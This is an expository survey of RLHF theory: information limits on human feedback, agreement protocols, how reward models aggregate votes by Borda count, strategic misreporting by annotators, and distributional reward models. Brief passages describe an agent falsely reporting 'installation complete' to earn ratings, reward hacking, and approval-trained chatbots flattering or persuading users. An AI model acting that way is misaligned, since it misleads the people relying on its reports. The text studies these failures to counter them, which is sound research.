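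In RLHF, letting the AI tell the evaluator more helps only if someone can check its messages against what happened, because the messages become part of what the evaluator judges. An agent rewarded for how its work appears will report "installation complete" whenever that earns a better rating. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements that take a lot of work, based on the full record, with many easier ones based on part of it. They would also like people to be able to question an AI about what it knows, but nobody has a reliable way to make it answer truthfully.

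*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a second model to read the full record and point out deception, while a third model checked these accusations and penalised the agent for the ones it confirmed. On a role-playing test with small language models, this reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative. The paper also proves that the agent will be honest if the expected penalty exceeds what it could gain by looking better and the checker's errors are small enough.

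Even an evaluator who sees everything an assistant did may approve of advice that turns out badly a month later, because the record ends when the task does. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which people mispredict the consequences of what they see, and proposes simulating those consequences before asking for feedback.

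## How much can be communicated: limits on bits and messages

In the file deletion game, a single bit from the AI to the person solved the problem. The person usually has to send far more than one bit to convey what they want to the AI. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits can pick out one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible goals. Two recent papers try to calculate limits that hold for any learner. One concerns how many bits feedback can carry, and the other how many messages a person and an AI need to exchange before they agree.

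### Two stages between wants and feedback

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the person who gives feedback as a communication channel with two stages:

U → H → Y

The target, U, is what a person really wants, H is the judgement she forms about a particular case, and Y is the feedback she gives. Suppose she wants a summary that her colleagues can use without reading the original. She skims the AI's draft, decides it is too vague and gives it two stars. Her judgement leaves out much of what she wants, and the rating omits much of that judgement, including her view that the draft is too vague.

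The capacity of a stage is the largest amount of mutual information it can pass on, measured in bits. Limited attention and memory restrict the judgement stage. The form of the feedback restricts the feedback stage, since a scale with eight ratings can carry at most three bits. The feedback depends on the target only through the judgement, so it can't reveal more about the target than the judgement does. The capacity C of the whole channel is therefore no more than the smaller of the two stages' capacities. Cao expects judgement to be the usual bottleneck, although a thumbs-up button carries at most one bit, which is less than almost any judgement contains.

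### The minimum error rate

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts capacity into a minimum error rate. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, the learner guesses one after seeing the feedback, and P is the probability that the guess is wrong. Someone who knows the guess could find the true target in two steps. She asks whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, she needs at most log₂ M more bits to learn which target is the true one. The uncertainty that remains after the guess is therefore at most 1 + P · log₂ M bits on average. It was log₂ M bits at the start, and the feedback removed at most C, so

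log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + P · log₂ M

which rearranges to

P ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 targets and 3 bits of capacity, this gives 1 − 4/10, so the learner errs at least 60% of the time whatever algorithm it uses. Its error rate may be much higher. If the feedback consists of answers to three yes-or-no questions, 128 targets are still consistent with the answers, and the learner guesses wrong more than 99% of the time. A channel that reveals the target 30% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing also carries 3 bits on average, but the learner then errs about 70% of the time.

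Under the same formula, a learner needs a capacity of at least 8 bits to err at most 10% of the time with 1,024 targets, and each doubling of the number of targets adds 0.9 bits. Cao takes this as a warning for systems that try to serve many values at once. The warning is less serious when wrong guesses do little harm. Cao multiplies the error rate by the smallest loss a wrong guess can cause, so the guaranteed loss is tiny if the closest alternatives are almost as good as the target.

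### Whether more labels help

The formula does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot push the error below the bound. Whether that is true depends on what the labels are about. In the theorem, the learner guesses one target from one piece of feedback. When the paper considers a dataset of many labels, it draws a new target for each one. The learner can use earlier labels to learn how people express themselves, but those labels contain no information about the new target. A chatbot that receives a one-line request from a stranger is in roughly this position, because it can learn from millions of earlier conversations what people usually mean by such a request, but not what this user means.

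The labels used in RLHF are closer to repeated evidence about one fixed target, such as what a company's labelers consider a good answer. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, set out the rule for this case. If the labels are independent of each other once the target is given, together they can carry as much information as the sum of what each carries alone. With n labels, the bound becomes

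P ≥ 1 − (nC + 1) / log₂ M

In the example, the lower bound on the error falls from 60% with one label to 30% with two and zero with three. Four noiseless ratings on an eight-point scale can identify the target exactly if the questions are well chosen, because they allow 8⁴ = 4,096 different sets of answers and there are only 1,024 possible targets. Similarly, in Xing's limit for inattentive voters, low attention raises the number of votes needed, but only zero attention makes the task impossible. More labels can therefore help when the target is fixed and the labels are independent.

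More labels can't correct a mistake that all the labels share. If a person forms one judgement and every later label expresses it, a developer who collects more labels can estimate that judgement more precisely, but can't learn anything about the target that the judgement left out. Cao's model excludes this case because it treats both stages, forming the judgement and expressing it, as independent from one label to the next. Shared mistakes are probably the more serious limit in practice, though a developer can get past them with new evidence or with people who have different blind spots.

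Cao also suggests that once a model has learned the useful signal, further training fits the quirks of the channel, which might explain why chatbots flatter their users. This is plausible and fits the earlier example of a labeler who overlooks errors in smooth prose. But Cao leaves measuring people's capacity to future work, so we don't yet know how close real feedback comes to the limit.

### Exchanging estimates until they match

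Feedback in Cao's model flows in one direction, but in a conversation both sides can respond. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two ideal Bayesian reasoners have the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the reasoners have seen different evidence. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such reasoners can get close to agreement quickly just by telling each other their current estimates. They need on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages, where ε is the allowed gap between their estimates and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

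*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, AAAI alignment track, March 2026) drops the assumption that the agents share a prior. Each task has D possible states, and an objective gives each state a value between 0 and 1. If a person and an AI are assessing a travel plan, the objective might be how good the plan is for her, and each state would be one combination of the circumstances that affect this. Each agent has its own prior over the states and some private knowledge that rules states out. The agents take turns announcing the value they currently expect. After each announcement, the listener can rule out any state in which the speaker would have announced something else.

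Without a shared prior, two agents can have the same evidence and still give different estimates. Nayebi therefore has them talk until they can construct a prior that is consistent with what both believe. As long as they haven't agreed, a message will soon surprise one of them and split a group of states that it could not previously tell apart. With D states, each agent can make at most D − 1 such splits, so for two agents this phase takes on the order of D messages. After that, they can use Aaronson's method. For M tasks and N agents, the total is

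O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

messages, where O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. For two agents and one task, it reduces to O(D + 1/(ε²δ²)). The table shows its size for ε = δ = 0.1 when the states are combinations of yes-or-no features:

| Yes-or-no features | States (D) | D + 1/(ε²δ²) | With a shared prior, 1/(ε²δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10,032 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11,024 | 1,000 |
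| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,058,576 | 1,000 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 1.07 billion | 1,000 |

At one message every ten seconds, day and night, the conversation about 20 features would last four months. The agents would spend almost all of that time building the shared prior. (The term 1/(ε²δ²) is larger than Aaronson's figure for pairs because Nayebi relies on Aaronson's result for groups of any size.) The bound stays the same if the agents replace exact estimates with rough ones such as "high", "medium" and "low".

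### How many messages are unavoidable

An upper bound shows that some method never needs more messages than this. It does not show that every method needs so many. Nayebi's most general lower bound is that, for some objectives and priors, any method must exchange at least on the order of

MN² · log(1/ε)

bits. D does not appear in it. For two agents, one task and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to about 13 bits, so there is a vast gap between what Nayebi proves necessary in general and the million messages that his method may use.

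Nayebi argues that the factor M makes encoding "all human values" intractable, but the bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives. With a thousand objectives, it is about 13,000 bits, roughly a page of text. It becomes unmanageable only if there are astronomically many objectives, such as one for every state of the world.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound on the number of bits for a restricted class of methods, and this bound grows with D multiplied by the distance between the two priors. The agents must first build a shared prior by a particular route, each bit of a message may change the likelihood of what they hear by no more than a fixed factor, and a few other conditions must hold. Nayebi considers the conditions natural because people usually change their minds gradually, but a single sentence such as "I'm allergic to nuts" can rule out half of all menus.

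### Limited reasoning and noisy messages

The agents described so far could calculate any average instantly. Nayebi also considers agents who have to estimate averages from random samples and whose messages contain a little noise. To interpret a message, such an agent has to simulate what the other agent might have said in many different situations, including how the other agent would have interpreted earlier messages. Each additional message multiplies the work, so the time in Nayebi's bound grows exponentially with D. Since D doubles with every yes-or-no feature, the time is doubly exponential in the number of features.

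Nayebi's formula gives a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits, even for two agents who share a prior, have one task and need only agree to within half the scale half the time. The formula also requires their conversation to resemble one between ideal reasoners. The number is again an upper bound for one method, so it proves little about how hard agreement is.

A separate lower bound is more informative. Suppose two agents' priors differ only about an event with a probability of e⁻ᴰ. An agent that learns only by random sampling would need on the order of eᴰ samples to come across it, or about 485 million when D is 20. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in its objective, is inevitable somewhere in any large set of states, and recommends testing the cases where mistakes would be most dangerous instead of covering everything evenly. That advice is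 sound, but the bound covers only agents that find differences by sampling, so it doesn't apply when a person already knows about a rare danger and mentions it.

### Structure and shared background

Nayebi defends the use of ideal reasoners by pointing out that if agreement is hard even for them, it can only be harder for real people. This is true of any particular task, but the analysis considers the worst possible tasks, and human preferences may be much easier to communicate. If each of 20 features simply adds to or subtracts from a plan's value, the person only has to convey 20 numbers, instead of a value for each of about a million combinations. A learner that knows about this structure can then calculate the value of every combination.

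People who talk to each other also share a language and much of a culture, and a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Such a model starts much closer to its user's prior than a randomly chosen agent would. It gets this information from existing text, which is easier to obtain than a person's time and attention. The conversation then only has to establish which of many familiar sets of preferences the user has.

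*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that two parties can agree quickly without a shared prior or full rationality. In its model, a person and a machine, such as a doctor and a diagnostic program, discuss a new case each day and then learn the true outcome. Both need only be calibrated, which means that when one puts the chance of recovery at, say, 70%, about 70% of those patients recover. This must hold separately for each value of the other's previous estimate.

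Calibration limits how long they can disagree. Whenever one of them replies with an estimate that differs from the other's last one by more than ε, the squared error falls by at least ε² on average. The squared error can't start above 1, so an average day has at most 1/ε² such replies. The conversation therefore ends within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds, which matches Aaronson's result and doesn't depend on the number of states. If the doctor names the treatment she thinks best instead of giving a probability, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds.

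The outcomes replace the prior that ideal reasoners share, because both parties use them to correct their errors. This reliance on outcomes makes the result harder to apply to preferences. A doctor eventually learns whether a patient recovered, but nobody observes how good an outcome truly was for someone. The person's own later judgment is the obvious substitute, but it may contain the same mistakes as their original feedback.

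### Agreeing without being right

Two agents can also agree while both are badly informed. Suppose a program and a computer each come in two versions, and the program works only if the versions match. The person knows the computer's version, the AI knows the program's, and every combination is equally likely. Both put the chance of success at 50%, so they agree before communicating, even though either could resolve the uncertainty by telling the other the version they know. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, describe the same problem with two random bits and work out when agreement does combine what both parties know.

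Their condition is that whenever the combined information would improve on a constant guess, at least one party's information alone must improve on it a little. The version example fails this condition because neither version number is useful alone. The condition holds when each party's facts simply add to the result, as with two lists of a plan's advantages. The paper proves that two ideal Bayesians who reach agreement this way are at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses everything both of them know.

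A further difficulty for value alignment is that Nayebi's criterion measures only the distance between the estimates. An AI can satisfy it either by learning a person's view of what is good for her or by persuading her to adopt its own. The agents in the model report their estimates honestly, so their agreement at least reflects the evidence they have. But a chatbot trained on approval has an incentive to agree with its user at once, which would end the conversation before either had learned anything.

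### Asking better questions

A yes-or-no question yields a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the AI is already 95% sure of the answer, it can expect to learn only 0.29 bits from asking. Ten questions that each halve the remaining possibilities would identify one of 1,024 targets, provided the answers were reliable. But a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and a utility gap of 1 between the options reveals at most 0.16 bits per comparison. By Fano's inequality, a learner would need at least 54 such comparisons to identify the target with a 5% error rate. Choosing each question based on the previous answers can't avoid this limit, because Scarlett and Cevher show that the total information is still at most the sum of the limits for each comparison.

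The alternative is to ask for richer answers. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns one person's idea of a value, such as respect, through a dialogue. It works in four steps:

- The system groups recorded examples of an agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the user one from each group. She explains in a sentence or more whether the agent was respectful.
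- A language model guesses which features her explanations depend on and suggests others she might consider. She can accept or reject these and revise her earlier answers.
- The system shows her the example about which it is least certain and asks her to explain that one too.
- A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the system, gives an example from a game in which agents pick apples in neighbouring orchards. The system might infer from a user's explanations that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then ask whether it also matters to her that the agent picks up garbage or steals apples. A single question like this can raise a consideration that none of the examples showed.

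The researchers tested the system on respect in the apple game and on dilemmas for a self-driving car. Participants also labeled 50 scenarios themselves, which provided test cases and training data for ordinary neural networks:

| | Respect (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reflective dialogue | 68%, from 4 examples | 65%, from 6 examples |
| Accuracy with explained examples but no reflection | 59% | 53% |
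| Accuracy of a network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Average length of the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Average time to label 50 scenarios | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |

Reflection improved accuracy in both studies, though the evidence from the second is weak (p = 0.05). Each example also yielded far more information than a plain label, but the advantage per minute of the person's time is much less clear. Thirty labels took about half as long as the dialogue, and in the driving study they gave a considerably better model. The dialogue did best where people's definitions were complicated and varied. The system ran on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models, so a newer version would probably make better use of what people said.

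An assistant can also save time by asking only when the answer is likely to matter. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested such an assistant on simulated users. With real people, asking questions may also change their views. Several participants in the study of respect changed their definition after reading the system's suggestions. Participants labeled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from the system moving their answers closer to the features it had proposed.

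## Many annotators, one reward model: how standard training counts votes

Fifteen minutes of dialogue can show what one person means by respect, but companies that train a chatbot for millions of people usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit one reward model to all of them. The model is given the prompt and the two answers, but not who chose between them or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but never reaches the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity and tastes, the instructions she followed, facts only she could see, and random errors in her judgement.

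The reward model must still give every answer a single score, so training has to merge conflicting judgements. Developers rarely choose the method, which follows from the Bradley-Terry formula and amounts to a voting rule.

### Why the score follows the average rate of winning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer wins against the others. Jean-Charles de Borda promoted an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

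Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training adjusts the scores until no small change improves the fit. For an answer A, this happens when

Σ logistic(r(A) − r(c)) = Σ P(A over c)

Both sums run over every answer c, and A's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A if it is compared with each answer once, and the right side is the number A actually gets. The function f(t) = Σ logistic(t − r(c)) gives the number of wins the model predicts for an answer with score t. Because f is the same for every answer and rises with t, an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

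The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score. It does not require people to follow the Bradley-Terry formula or to agree with each other.

### When a mild majority outvotes a minority in need

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users slightly prefer other content, which is worth 1 to them, and 20% badly need the aid information, which is worth 10 to them. Averaged over all users, the aid information is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and the other content is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts it ahead by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. RLHF then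 trains the chatbot to say less about grants.

This happens because each vote counts the same, however much the voter has at stake. Noisy choices reduce this effect a little, because people with mild preferences make more mistakes. If all users chose with β = 1, the well-off users would pick the aid information 27% of the time and the remaining users would almost always pick it, but the other content would still win 58% of the votes.

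A better analysis of the same votes can't recover the average benefit. If half of users gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, the average benefit is +1, while if half gain 1 and half lose 3, it is −1. Users who never err would split their votes evenly in both cases. Asking people to rate each answer's value would solve this in principle, because a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns their average. That gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which helps the low-income students but, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, could be dangerous elsewhere.

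They also found that votes rank answers by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Grant information breaks this condition because its value varies far more from user to user than that of the other content.

### A third answer that changes the winner

With more than two answers, the fitted reward can go against the majority as well as the average. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody ever makes a mistake:

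| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average rate of winning | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to B, but B comes first because it always beats C. The model even predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time. If the developer removes C, only the 60–40 vote between A and B remains, and A comes first. (In the earlier example of inattentive voters, a similar reversal came from differences in attention. Here everyone pays full attention.)

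C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B, since both groups rank it just below B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of one answer, so a reward can depend on how many paraphrases the developer happened to sample. They are more positive about how Borda handles disagreement in general. It favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, though critics complain that this rewards blandness.

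Real training departs from the theorem's conditions, and each departure changes the result. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no reward function fits the votes exactly, training finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. In the table's example, A would come first if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

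Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, it can even rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers to it. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and other comparisons may affect the fit more than the unanimous one. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The resulting rule instead ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, and it would put A first.

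### Why annotators can gain by misreporting

Under Borda, an annotator can help her favorite by lying about how she ranks its rivals. In the example, B leads because every annotator prefers it to C. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's average drops below 60% and A comes first.

B's supporters can also misreport their preferences. Suppose all of A's supporters have ranked C above B. B's supporters, the other 40% of annotators, prefer C to A, so they now do better by ranking C first. C then wins every comparison with B and 40% of those with A, for an average win rate of 70%. The reward model therefore scores C highest, even though every annotator considers it worse than B.

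Some newer methods learn a separate reward function for each labeler or group and then combine them, but labelers can still gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two methods meant for labelers with diverse preferences. For one of them, the paper constructs a case in which a single labeler ruins the result for everyone else by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

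They also proved that any method under which no labeler can gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of labelers. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeler's preferences or always choose between the same two options. Under further assumptions about the available policies, taking the median of the labelers' estimated preferences leaves only a small incentive to lie, and that incentive shrinks as each labeler provides more data.

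It is harder to judge how much this matters in practice. A contractor who sees random pairs and doesn't know how others voted would struggle to exploit the rule, but an organised group of users who all rate answers on one political topic would find it much easier.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They built two versions. One predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing A over B is then

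Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores, so it can also represent two opposed camps. Training adjusts either version to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

To test this, the team used a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They pooled the two kinds of label without marking which was which. At first the model could predict the instruction from the prompt, because the harmlessness data consisted mostly of harmful requests. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction, so part of the conflict was artificial.

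They then checked which answers each reward model preferred. One test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The other test measured how often the model agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful:

| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
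|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the low end of their predicted range, the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. Predicting the range did not help by itself. A harmful but informative answer scores well under one instruction and badly under the other, so its range is wide and its low end is poor. A polite refusal has a lower average score but a narrower range, so it often ranks above the harmful answer.

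The drop from 25.1% to 13.4% amounts to 22 of the 187 pairs, which is convincing, but the drop to 20.3% is only nine pairs and could be chance. The team did not train a chatbot on these rewards. The experiment dates from 2023 and used a small Llama 2 model, so its rates do not describe current chatbots.

The spread also showed that the labels conflicted. In the bell-curve version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels, and only 53% with a mixture of the two. A developer who saw such a drop after merging two datasets would have reason to look for hidden context.

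### What later work found

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied naturally occurring disagreement in two similar datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or vague prompts. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the sampled HelpSteer2 pairs, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

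Standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. Reward models that predicted a spread of rewards distinguished the two kinds of pair better. This is stronger evidence for the approach than the original test, because the disagreement was real.

In the bell-curve version, though, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale of either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with two coarse labels for each answer, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. If the bar for "acceptable" is 0 and the bar for "excellent" is 1, an answer that clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard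 deviation of 1. With probabilities of 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

The ambiguity of scale would not by itself change a ranking by the low end, since doubling the mean and the spread doubles the low end too. In practice, though, without the extra labels the predicted mean and spread were strongly correlated, and the model performed about as well as plain Bradley-Terry. With labels from a language model, accuracy after training on MultiPref rose from 71.7% to 80.4% on one benchmark but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% on another. Some of the gain may come from the language model's own judgement of quality rather than a better estimate of spread. Ranking by the low end again selected better answers, this time according to a separate, stronger reward model.

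A bell curve also has only one peak, so it suits small differences of opinion better than a split into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' scores often form clusters or opposite poles. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and did so more often for answers that divided annotators more.

### Disagreement, noise and forced choices

None of this shows why a score is spread out. In the earlier example where A won 73% of its comparisons with B, noise and firm disagreement produced the same votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous votes can distinguish these two causes, or detect a third, in which people see no difference and pick at random because the form requires an answer.

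Asking the same person twice separates firm disagreement from noisy or random choices. In this example, two different annotators will contradict each other 39% of the time, whatever the cause. One annotator will also contradict herself 39% of the time if everyone has the same noisy preference, but never if 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. A "no preference" button then shows how many people were picking at random. The method assumes that an annotator's two answers are linked only by her stable preference, so it would overstate firm disagreement if she remembered her first answer and tried to be consistent. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated votes.

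### Spread from too little data

A reward model's score can also be uncertain because few people have judged the answer. The usual error bars on a reward model measure only this lack of data because, as *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, the Bradley-Terry model treats all other variation as noise in the choice. With enough votes, these error bars would become tiny even if the annotators were evenly split.

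*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that accounts for this second kind of uncertainty. The method learns from a fixed set of comparisons between recorded behaviours, some of which people compared much less often than others. For each behaviour, it estimates the probability of beating an average rival, using a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of votes for and against. If we start with one imaginary vote on each side, a behaviour that won three of four comparisons has an estimated rate of 67%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. A behaviour that won 300 of 400, the same share, has an estimated rate of 75%, with a standard deviation of only 2 points.

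The method turns these estimates into a range of possible rewards and trains a policy to do well in bad cases. It scores a policy by its conditional value at risk, the average of its worst outcomes, here the worst 10%. For example, a route that always earns 5 scores 5. A route that earns 8 nine times in ten and loses 10 otherwise has a higher average, 6.2, but scores −10, so the policy takes the safer route.

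In a simulated task, an ant-like robot had to reach a goal on the far side of a risky area. Compared with ordinary preference learning, the method cut the average time in that area from 58 steps to 22. Its average reward was slightly lower (−1,896 against −1,815), but its average over the worst 10% of runs was much better (−2,215 against −3,092). Replacing the informative vote counts with uniform ones, or the worst-case criterion with an ordinary average, worsened the worst runs and increased the time in the risky area.

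These tests favoured caution by design. The researchers made movement unpredictable in the risky areas, so behaviour there varied more and each example appeared in fewer comparisons. As a result, the dangerous behaviours had the least data. The same policy would also avoid things that are unfamiliar but harmless.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models on safety data and report that their method reduced harmful answers. Distributional preference learning improved safety too, but they suggest it had less scope to help because all the labels prioritized safety. That explanation fits how the methods differ, since distributional preference learning looks for conflicting labels and their method looks for scarce ones.

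### What each kind of uncertainty calls for

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both kinds. It estimates the lack of data from how far several separately trained models differ, and disagreement from how far annotators' ratings differ. It then treats both as reasons to trust an action's score less. This is simple, but the right response depends on the cause:

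| Why the score is uncertain | What more votes would do | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Few people have judged the answer | Settle the question | Collect more comparisons, and meanwhile ask or act cautiously |
| People choose noisily | Average out the noise | Pool the votes |
| People see no difference or can't choose | Little, if the form forces a choice | Allow "no preference", or ask a clearer question |
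| People firmly disagree | Measure the split more precisely | Adapt to the user, or decide openly whose preference prevails |

The middle two rows and the last row follow Saravanan and colleagues, who recommend that a system remove noise, ask again or abstain, and personalise. Only a lack of data resembles the uncertainty in the off-switch game, where a person can resolve the AI's doubt by answering. If annotators firmly disagree, asking one of them reveals only what that person wants.

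Penalising spread is therefore a questionable response to disagreement. It worked on the jailbreak prompts because one of the conflicting goals was to prevent harm. In the college example, the aid information is worth 1 less than the other content to 80% of users and 10 more to the rest. Its average advantage is 1.2, but its low end is −1, so a model that ranks by the low end would place it below the other content, as Borda does. The chatbot would do better to ask each student whether paying for college is a concern, which would make the hidden context part of the prompt.

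## Choosing an aggregation rule: average welfare, voting axioms and minorities

A chatbot has to choose between students only when it can't ask each one whether money is a concern, or when the same rule must apply to everyone, such as a rule about what the chatbot refuses to do. In those cases, standard RLHF follows the Borda count. A developer could instead aim for the highest average benefit, agreement with majorities, or the best result for whichever group does worst.

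### How much average benefit votes can lose

Utilitarians judge a rule by the average benefit it brings. They argue that a gain matters equally whoever receives it, so a large benefit to a few people can outweigh a slight inconvenience to many. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how far training on comparisons can fall short of this standard. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2.5 means users may get only 40% of the average benefit they could have had.

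In their model, every answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and all users follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β. In the college example, the aid information is worth 1 to the 20% of students who need it, and the other content is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80%. At β = 5, the students who need aid choose the aid information 99.3% of the time, and the others choose it 38% of the time. The aid information therefore wins only 50.1% of the votes overall, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of the other content (0.20 against 0.08).

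Votes understate strong preferences because the logistic curve flattens. At β = 5, a utility difference of 0.1 raises a person's chance of choosing the answer they prefer from 50% to 62%, but a difference ten times as large raises it only to 99%. If the chance rose in a straight line with the difference, the share of votes would reveal the average difference exactly. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) likewise finds that standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

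Now suppose there are many other answers, each worth as much as the other content, and every comparison is a tie. The votes then contain no clue about which answer is the valuable one, so any method will almost always pick one of the others. By making the majority's benefit smaller and adjusting the size of the groups to preserve the ties, Gölz and colleagues push the ratio up to

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

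If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion than this, however many users there are. RLHF can't guarantee lower distortion even if users provide more comparisons.

| β | Chance of choosing the better answer when utilities differ by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
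| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25 |

Oddly, the guarantee gets worse as people make fewer mistakes, because their mistakes are what reveals how strong their preferences are.

### Nash learning and the reference model

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the share of people who prefer each answer to each of the others, instead of a single score for each answer. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. If one answer wins a majority against every rival, Nash learning picks it. In the earlier three-answer example, it would pick A, which 60% of annotators preferred to B, whereas RLHF put B first. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two to one, it gives each answer a third of the time.

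Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. Write U(x) for the average utility of x, and ℓ for the average slope of the logistic curve between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1, divided by β. The curve's steepest slope, also divided by β, is 1/4. For any two answers or policies x and y,

(share preferring x to y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y))

Let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the votes against any rival, so the left side is at least 0. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which matches the lower bound. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad.

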